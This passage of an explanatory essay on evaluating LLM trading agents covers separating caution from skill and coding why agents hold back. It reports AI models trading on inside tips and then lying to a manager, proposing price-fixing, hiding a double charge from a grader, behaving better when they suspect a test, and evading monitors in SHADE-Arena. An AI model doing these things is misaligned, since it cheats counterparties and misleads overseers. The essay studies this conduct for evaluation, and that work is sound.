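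Cash levels help explain some of the other results. When the AI-Trader models traded cryptocurrencies during a two-week fall, DeepSeek-v3.1 lost 12.18%, while the index lost 14.30%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's high cash position, which peaked at 41%, and its purchases after prices had dropped. But an agent that held the index and kept just 15% in cash would also have lost about 12.2%. DeepSeek's smaller loss is therefore not evidence that it chose its coins well. It may have timed its cash holdings well, or it may hold a lot of cash in any market.

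In LiveTradeBench, Meta's Llama4-Scout invested more cautiously than GPT-5. It always kept more than 20% of its money in cash and returned 4.65%, while GPT-5 nearly always kept less than 10% in cash and returned 5.31%. If Llama4-Scout had invested 90% of its money instead of 80%, the same choices would have returned about 5.2%, so its larger cash holding could account for most of the gap.

Gemini-2.5-Pro is harder to classify. It moved money into cash before a sharp fall on 10 October 2025 and lost less than any other model that day, but over the whole test it had the second-lowest return and the fifth-highest volatility of the 21 models. One day of successful caution is a poor guide to how cautious an agent was overall.

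When the market fell, all the agents in StockBench did worse than a portfolio of the same shares bought at the start and left alone, and when it rose they did better. Caution doesn't explain this, because holding cash would have had the opposite effect. The agents may have favoured riskier shares or made poor choices during the fall.

Yu and colleagues tried to test for skill more directly by recalculating each agent's returns as if its decisions had taken effect several days late. If an agent chooses at random, late decisions should be no worse than timely ones. On Polymarket, delay lowered the agents' returns by about two percentage points on average, but with US shares a two-day delay made almost no difference. Their published formula also leaves out more days as the delay gets longer, which lowers returns in a rising market even for an agent with no skill. The Polymarket result is better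 evidence of skill because most models were losing money there, so leaving out days should have raised their returns.

Scoring individual decisions gives an evaluator far more data than scoring final balances. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* examined 9,101 purchases and sales. In the title, "beta" means returns from exposure to the market, and "alpha" means returns beyond that. Twenty trading days after a decision, the shares that agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of a fund tracking the US market, and the shares they had sold were 0.94% ahead, so choosing which to buy and which to sell added almost nothing.

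The researchers also replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same industry, keeping the day and whether the agent was buying or selling. The random version raises or lowers its market exposure at the same times as the agent, so this comparison measures how well the agent chooses shares and leaves out most of the effect of caution.

### Markets with a known value

In a simulated market, the evaluator can know what an asset is worth and run the test as often as needed. A hundred simulated years would reduce the standard error of the Sharpe ratio to 0.1. If every agent trades on the same price histories, some of the remaining luck cancels out when their results are compared.

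*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) uses a market of this kind, taken from experiments with people. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, while cash earns 5%. After 30 periods, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the same return as cash, so the share is worth 14 throughout.

If the price is 12, an agent should buy if it cares only about its average profit. A cautious agent might prefer cash, because the dividend is uncertain. If the price is 18, the average dividend is only 3.9% of the price, and the share will eventually be worth 14. Selling now raises the agent's average profit and removes the risk, so a cautious agent should sell.

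An agent that keeps its shares when it could sell them at 18 may therefore lack skill, or it may hope to sell them to someone else for more. That hope makes no sense in the last period, when nobody can resell, so refusing to sell overpriced shares then is evidence of low skill. Refusing to buy cheap shares is consistent with either caution or low skill.

The evaluator can also change the asset's value during the test. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) raises it from 100 to 120 and later cuts it to 90. Prices followed the value more closely when language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, so the models were generally trading in the right direction. After each change, the direction of a single agent's trades would be evidence of its skill, and their size would be evidence of how much risk it accepts.

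Success in such a market doesn't show that an agent can value a real company from news and accounts. A model may also recall the answer to the dividend experiment, as it may with the famous social dilemmas, but the evaluator can reduce that risk by changing the numbers.

### Scoring the forecast and the stake separately

In betting and prediction markets, an evaluator can ask the agent for a probability before it places a bet, then score the forecast and the size of the bet separately. The usual yardstick for size is the Kelly rule, which maximises the average logarithm of the bettor's wealth and so the long-run rate at which it grows. For a contract that costs q dollars and pays $1 if an event happens, a bettor who puts the probability at p should stake this share of its money:

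(p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

Suppose many such contracts cost 50 cents each, and the events happen 60% of the time. Agent G forecasts 60% and stakes 5% of its money each time, while Agent H forecasts 52% and stakes 20%.

| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% | 52% |
| Average squared forecast error | 0.240 | 0.246 |
| Kelly stake for its own forecast | 20% | 4% |
| Actual stake | 5% | 20% |
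| Average gain per bet | 1% | 4% |

Agent H made four times as much profit with worse forecasts. It staked five times what its forecast justified, and still profited because the events were more likely than it thought. If its forecast of 52% had been right, the average bet would still have made a small profit, but its money would have shrunk by about 1.2% per bet in the long run. This is because a bettor who loses 20% needs to gain 25% to recover.

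We would need about 600 unrelated questions to tell G's forecasts from H's at two standard errors, but an agent can answer that many much sooner than it can trade for 28 years.

Agent G stakes a quarter of the Kelly stake, which isn't necessarily a mistake. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes reducing the Kelly stake as standard practice when the probability is only an estimate, and uses a quarter itself. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) warns that the full Kelly stake can be far too large when forecasters overestimate their advantage. An agent that always stakes about a quarter is probably being cautious. An agent whose stakes vary widely between similar bets is probably bad at choosing stakes. Its average stake could hide this, just as random errors looked like risk aversion in the Danish experiments.

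Sports betting tests suggest that this separation matters for current models. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models made similar predictions but differed sharply in betting discipline. In *KellyBench* (2026), agents bet on a season of English Premier League football. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and several were ruined in some runs. Too much caution can't explain these losses, because an agent that never bet would have kept all its money. But we can't tell from the losses alone whether the forecasts or the stakes were worse.

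Evaluators can separate how much risk an agent takes from how well it chooses by holding one of them fixed. *Beyond Forecasting* reuses stored forecasts and changes only the rules that turn them into bets. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) does the reverse. The model gives only a signal for each asset, and a shared program decides how much to trade.

The second approach also prevents a line in the instructions from changing how much an agent invests. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agents told that they had a low tolerance for risk rarely traded. The experimenter removed them and kept those with medium and high tolerance. The low-risk agents' small profits would not have shown how well GPT-5.2 can forecast.

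### Refusing to trade on an inside tip

An agent may also pass up a trade because it is illegal. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager that receives an inside tip and later reports to a fictional boss. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the model traded on the tip and then concealed it without being told to lie. The researchers kept the pressure to perform and the chance to profit the same, but varied the instructions from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging the trade. This substantially changed how often the model traded on the tip.

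An agent that declines such a trade gives up profit, and the Sharpe ratio doesn't correct for this. Suppose an agent normally earns an excess return of 5% a year at 10% volatility, which gives a ratio of 0.5. A tip about a merger would let it put a tenth of its money into a share that jumps 30% in a day, adding 3 percentage points to its return. Its volatility would rise only to about 10.4%, so its ratio would rise to 0.77. An honest agent stays at 0.5 and looks less skilled than an equally skilled agent that broke the law.

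Restraint costs the agent 3 percentage points here. To check that the agent could have made the trade, an evaluator can run a paired task in which the same merger news is announced publicly and the price has not yet moved. An agent that buys after the announcement but not after the tip evidently recognises the profit. An agent that buys in neither case may be too cautious to bet on a merger, or may not understand what the news means for the price.

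Recognising a profitable tip doesn't seem to require a very capable model. *When Agents Collude* (2026) repeats the scenario with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In a published example, the agent expects a substantial profit, buys the shares before the news breaks, and later tells its manager that it was "just lucky". One example doesn't show how often the model does this. But if a model that small can recognise a profitable tip, lack of skill is a weak explanation for why a much stronger model declines one.

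## Reasons for holding back: principle, fear of a penalty, or suspicion of a test

When a highly capable model declines a profitable inside tip, it probably does so by choice. We still don't know why, and the reason matters for predicting what the model will do when nobody is likely to notice.

Suppose Agents J, K and L each haggle honestly with the wholesaler and pay $25 a case for 100 cases, when a false rival quote would have cut the price to $20. All three know how to invent the quote, so each gives up $500. Agent J won't say anything false. Agent K expects the wholesaler to call the rival. Agent L suspects it's in a test and an evaluator is reading its messages. If their owner sends them to a real supplier who can't check quotes, Agent J will still pay $25, and the other two will probably lie.

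Agent K's honesty is still useful, because a marketplace could maintain it by auditing messages and fining liars. Agent L's good record is almost no evidence of how it would behave in real trade, since its reason for behaving well disappears when the test ends.

### What the agents wrote

Andon Labs looked for motives in the models' reasoning text, which a model writes before it acts. In one published passage, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected a plan to raise prices with a competitor as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this apparent fear of consequences with the ethical reasons that Claude models before Opus 4.6 often gave. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

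The passage from Opus 4.8 is more ambiguous than this contrast suggests. "Risky" points to caution, but an agent that avoids a move because it breaks the rules could be showing ethical restraint. Opus 4.8 also wondered whether someone might report it before it joined the price-fixing agreement that no rule seemed to forbid. Joining fits both motives too, because without a rule against it, the model had no rule to obey and less reason to fear a penalty. Andon Labs' post on X, *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), leaves out this uncertainty and describes the model as "Scared of getting caught".

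Ethical statements can also be a poor guide to conduct. Early in one run, Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, when a price war was reducing its profits, it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement to a competitor. Andon Labs reports that it reasoned that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" and that at worst the competitor would ignore the proposal. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed minimum prices.

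Fable 5's change of course doesn't prove that its ethical statement was empty, because the price war could have raised the gain from collusion enough to outweigh a reluctance that hadn't changed. The evaluator could check this by comparing the gain from collusion when Fable 5 made the statement with the gain when it changed course.

NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, an unsigned news summary, describes another ambiguous case. Fable 5 told a competitor in writing that it would not join any agreement to fix prices, but in its private reasoning it favoured matching the competitors' higher prices. US law generally allows a seller to match a competitor's price without an agreement, so Fable 5 may have been obeying the law, but it may also have been avoiding a written record.

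### Why refuse insurance fraud?

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, but it also refused actions that Andon Labs considered more benign than some it took. Andon Labs suggests that what Fable 5 refuses may depend on how easily someone could detect the act, since soft deception and unspoken price collusion are harder to spot than outright fraud. NeuronFeed reports this explanation as a finding, but Andon Labs calls it speculative and warns against relying too much on one evaluation.

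Fable 5 may instead consider fraud worse. Insurance fraud is plainly a crime against the insurer, while people disagree about how wrong it is to bluff over a price. Price-fixing fits this explanation less well, since Fable 5 had called it illegal and unethical. But it also fits the detectability explanation badly, because Fable 5 proposed collusion to other agents in messages that anyone reviewing the run could read.

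Another difference is that Fable 5 started the price-fixing itself, whereas Andon Labs pushed it towards fraud. A model might recognise such a push as an attempt to catch it misbehaving. Anthropic found signs of this in Opus 5, which sometimes classified a request internally as attempted manipulation without mentioning this in its output. Alternatively, Fable 5 may have learned in training to refuse anything labelled as fraud.

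To compare these explanations, an evaluator could make the fraud hard to detect and the price-fixing easy to detect. The insurer might pay small claims without checking them, while a regulator reads every message between competitors. If Fable 5's choices depend on the risk of detection, it should become more likely to commit fraud and less likely to fix prices. If it treats fraud as worse, it should still refuse the fraud. The agent would also have to discover the insurer's policy itself, so that nobody is pushing it towards either act.

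### Varying detection, penalty and harm

In real business, the chance of detection, the penalty and the harm often rise together. A large fraud hurts more people, attracts more investigation and brings a longer sentence than a small one. To find out which of these an agent responds to, an evaluator has to vary them independently.

For the order of 100 cases, the evaluator could give the agent three facts, each with two possible values. The wholesaler checks 5% or 50% of quotes. The fine for a false quote is $100 or $800. The discount comes out of the wholesaler's marketing budget or the salesperson's wages. This gives eight versions of the task, with the following average fines for lying.

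| | $100 fine | $800 fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a check | $5 | $40 |
| 50% chance of a check | $50 | $400 |

The lie saves $500, which is more than the average fine in every version, so lying is profitable on average. If the average fine were more than $500, an agent that cared only about profit would also tell the truth, and its honesty would show neither restraint nor caution. Garra's pricing experiment has this problem, because agents that lowered their prices when expected damages were deducted from their profits may only have been trying to increase those profits.

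An evaluator can then compare the agent's behaviour with what each motive would lead it to do. The last column of the table adds a fourth change, making the task look more like a test.

| Why the agent doesn't lie | Checks more likely | Larger fine | Salesperson pays | More signs of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a rule against lying | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Cares who gets hurt | No change | No change | Lies less | May lie more, if nobody seems real |
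| Fears the fine | Lies less | Lies less, mainly when checks are likely | No change | Depends on what it expects the test to punish |
| Wants to pass a test of honesty | Little change | Little change | May lie less | Lies less |
| Doesn't know how to use a false quote | No change | No change | No change | No change |

An agent that follows a rule against lying and one that doesn't know how to lie produce the same results. The evaluator therefore needs to establish the agent's ability first, using the harmless version of the task, in which the rival's $20 quote is real.

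If an agent avoids lying because it fears a fine, raising the fine should affect it much more when checks are likely. Raising the fine from $100 to $800 adds $35 to the average cost of lying if the chance of a check is 5%, and $350 if it is 50%. An agent that responds equally in both cases may be treating the large fine as a sign that lying is seriously wrong.

With 100 runs of each version, the evaluator could detect an effect of about 7 percentage points on the rate of lying from any one factor. The evaluator could detect that the effect of the fine depends on the chance of a check only if that effect differed by about 14 points between one chance and another.

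The evaluator could measure caution separately by adding an honest but risky move, such as an offer so low that the wholesaler might close the agent's account. An agent that neither makes this offer nor tells the lie may be avoiding risk in general.

We have only anecdotal evidence that models consider what others can check. During Opus 4.8's testing, Anthropic reviewed 780 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. In one transcript, a version of the model without the usual safeguards was given a biology task with two conflicting aims. It favoured the aim that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other.

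The agent may also not believe the stated chance of a check. If it suspects that an evaluator reads every message, telling it that the wholesaler checks 5% of quotes won't convince it that it is unobserved.

### How suspicion of a test changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test or simulation. It can increase misconduct when the model decides that nobody will get hurt. For example, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Evaluation awareness can also reduce misconduct, as when Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the simulation might contain, according to Andon Labs.

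Whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse may depend on what it thinks the evaluator is scoring. Vending-Bench scores the final bank balance, so a model that wants to do well has a reason to invent quotes. In a safety test, the same model has a reason to be honest. This could be another reason why Opus 5 behaved well in Anthropic's simulated investigations and badly towards suppliers.

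Opus 4.8 is good at recognising tests when asked. Anthropic showed it transcripts and asked how likely each was to be a synthetic evaluation. It easily distinguished fully simulated conversations from 89 real sessions in which Anthropic's staff had used Claude for coding. It had more trouble with tests that continued real sessions and let the model use real software tools. Evaluators of trading agents could similarly build tests from real negotiations.

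The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models could tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks. It later repeated the test with prompts that brought out the ability better.

| Model | First test | Repeat with better prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% correct | 72% correct |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% correct | 86% correct |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 95% correct |

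A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In the institute's first study, Opus 4.8 brought up the possibility of a test in 26.3% of runs. In a later study with more realistic scenarios, Opus 5 did so in 9.8%, although it was better at recognising tests.

But a model can also represent a test internally without mentioning it. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and applied it to tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's training. In about 5% of them, the descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the tool to give a precise rate.

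To find out whether this awareness changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it in an earlier version of Opus 4.8. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it read one sentence about an AI being tested and another about an AI having an ordinary conversation. The difference between the recordings gave them a pattern associated with testing, which they weakened while the model went through 200 simulated scenarios. They did the same with two related patterns, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed.

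Weakening any of the three patterns made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. It deceived people more often, left out more important facts and helped more with misuse. In the scenarios where misbehaviour increased most, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or didn't mention it in its answer. Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness may make Opus 4.8 slightly more honest and thorough.

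Some of the extra misconduct may have come from damage to the model, since the interference lowered the quality of its output. Weakening unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misconduct, though by less. The model also tended to mention tests in the scenarios used, so the effect could be smaller in others.

Repeating this in Vending-Bench would help explain Opus 4.8's low balance. If the model began inventing quotes and paying less for stock, its suspicion of a test had probably been making it more honest. If its balance fell instead, the interference might have made it worse at running the business.

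Suspicion of a test also complicates Andon Labs' comparison with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that mentions of testing peaked with Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have written about integrity because it valued it, or because it thought an evaluator was looking for integrity.

### How far to trust the reasoning text

A model's reasoning text can still show restraint that isn't visible in its score. Anthropic checked 350 transcripts of Opus 5 working on cybersecurity and AI research tasks. In 16 of them, the model found a way to get more points but decided not to use it, because doing so would have gamed the test or defeated the purpose of the task. Judged by scores alone, the model would look slightly less capable in these runs.

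Models also often write down intentions that they have a reason to hide. In the SHADE-Arena test, evaluators tell an agent to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious, and warn it that the monitor can read its reasoning. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's reasoning mentioned the side task in about 93% of runs anyway, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7 and 21% for Claude Mythos Preview. Reasoning text that contains no plan to cheat is therefore fairly good evidence that Opus 4.8 had no such plan, but weak evidence that Mythos Preview had none.

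However, the written reasoning can leave out considerations that may have affected a decision. While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 noticed that two overlapping rules would charge the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, Anthropic's translation tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care". The final report contained the inflated total and no note. Someone who read only the reasoning would have expected the report to disclose the overlap.

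Measures of how often reasoning and output disagree also give conflicting results. In Anthropic's simulated investigations, the rate of visible mismatches fell by more than half between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in the UK AI Security Institute's test of whether models would continue sabotaging safety research, Anthropic reports that the rate rose from 2.7% for Opus 4.7 to 5.4% for Opus 4.8. Neither measure shows how often a model gives misleading reasons in a negotiation.

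### Coding every decision instead of choosing quotations

A Vending-Bench run contains thousands of messages, so a reader can find a quotation to support almost any motive. If a model mentions ethics in one message in a thousand, five runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages each will contain about 15 to 30 examples. Fable 5's published reasoning includes an ethical objection, a worry about risk and an excuse based on the simulation. Quoting only one of these would give a misleading picture of the model.

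Evaluators can classify the agent's reasoning behind every relevant decision. They first list the events that count, such as each invitation to fix prices and each time a supplier asks about rival quotes, whether the agent went ahead or refused. They then settle on a set of categories and practise applying them to some transcripts, which they leave out of the results.

| Category | What the agent gives as a reason |
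|---|---|
| Ethics | The move is wrong or would hurt someone |
| Rule | A law or instruction forbids it |
| Penalty | Someone might catch, report or punish the agent |
| Test | An evaluator may be watching, or nobody involved is real |
| Business | The move wouldn't pay, for example because a partner would cheat |
| None | The agent gives no reason |

A passage can belong to several categories. Opus 4.8's refusal would count under "rule" and probably also under "penalty" because it uses the word "risky", though that word could also describe a business risk.

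Two people classify each passage independently, without seeing the model's name, its score or what it did next. They may still recognise a model by its style, so the evaluator can ask them to guess the model and check whether they do better than chance. Language models could do some of the classifying, preferably models from several companies. In one of the studies Anthropic reports, three judge models from different developers scored every transcript.

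The evaluator should also report how often the raters agreed. Suppose two raters each put 40 of 200 passages under "ethics", and 30 of those passages are the same. They agree on 30 passages that belong there and 150 that don't, or 90% of the total. But if each had picked 40 passages at random, they would have agreed on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

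A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the kappa for "penalty" were only 0.2, the evaluator couldn't claim much about whether the agent feared punishment.

The evaluator can then compare the stated reasons with the decisions. Suppose an agent receives 100 invitations to fix prices, with these results.

| Reason given | Refused | Accepted | Share refused |
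|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics but not penalty | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Penalty but not ethics | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The agent refused only slightly more often when it mentioned ethics than when it mentioned neither ethics nor a penalty, and that difference could easily be chance. It refused much more often when it mentioned a penalty. Quoting only the 18 ethical refusals could therefore mislead readers about why the agent held back. The evidence would be weaker if the invitations came from only a few runs.

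Even a strong pattern doesn't show that the stated reason caused the refusal, since the agent may have decided first and explained itself afterwards. The evaluator can test this by changing the fact the agent cited. If the agent says it fears being reported, the evaluator can run it again in a market where nobody can report it and count how many invitations it accepts.
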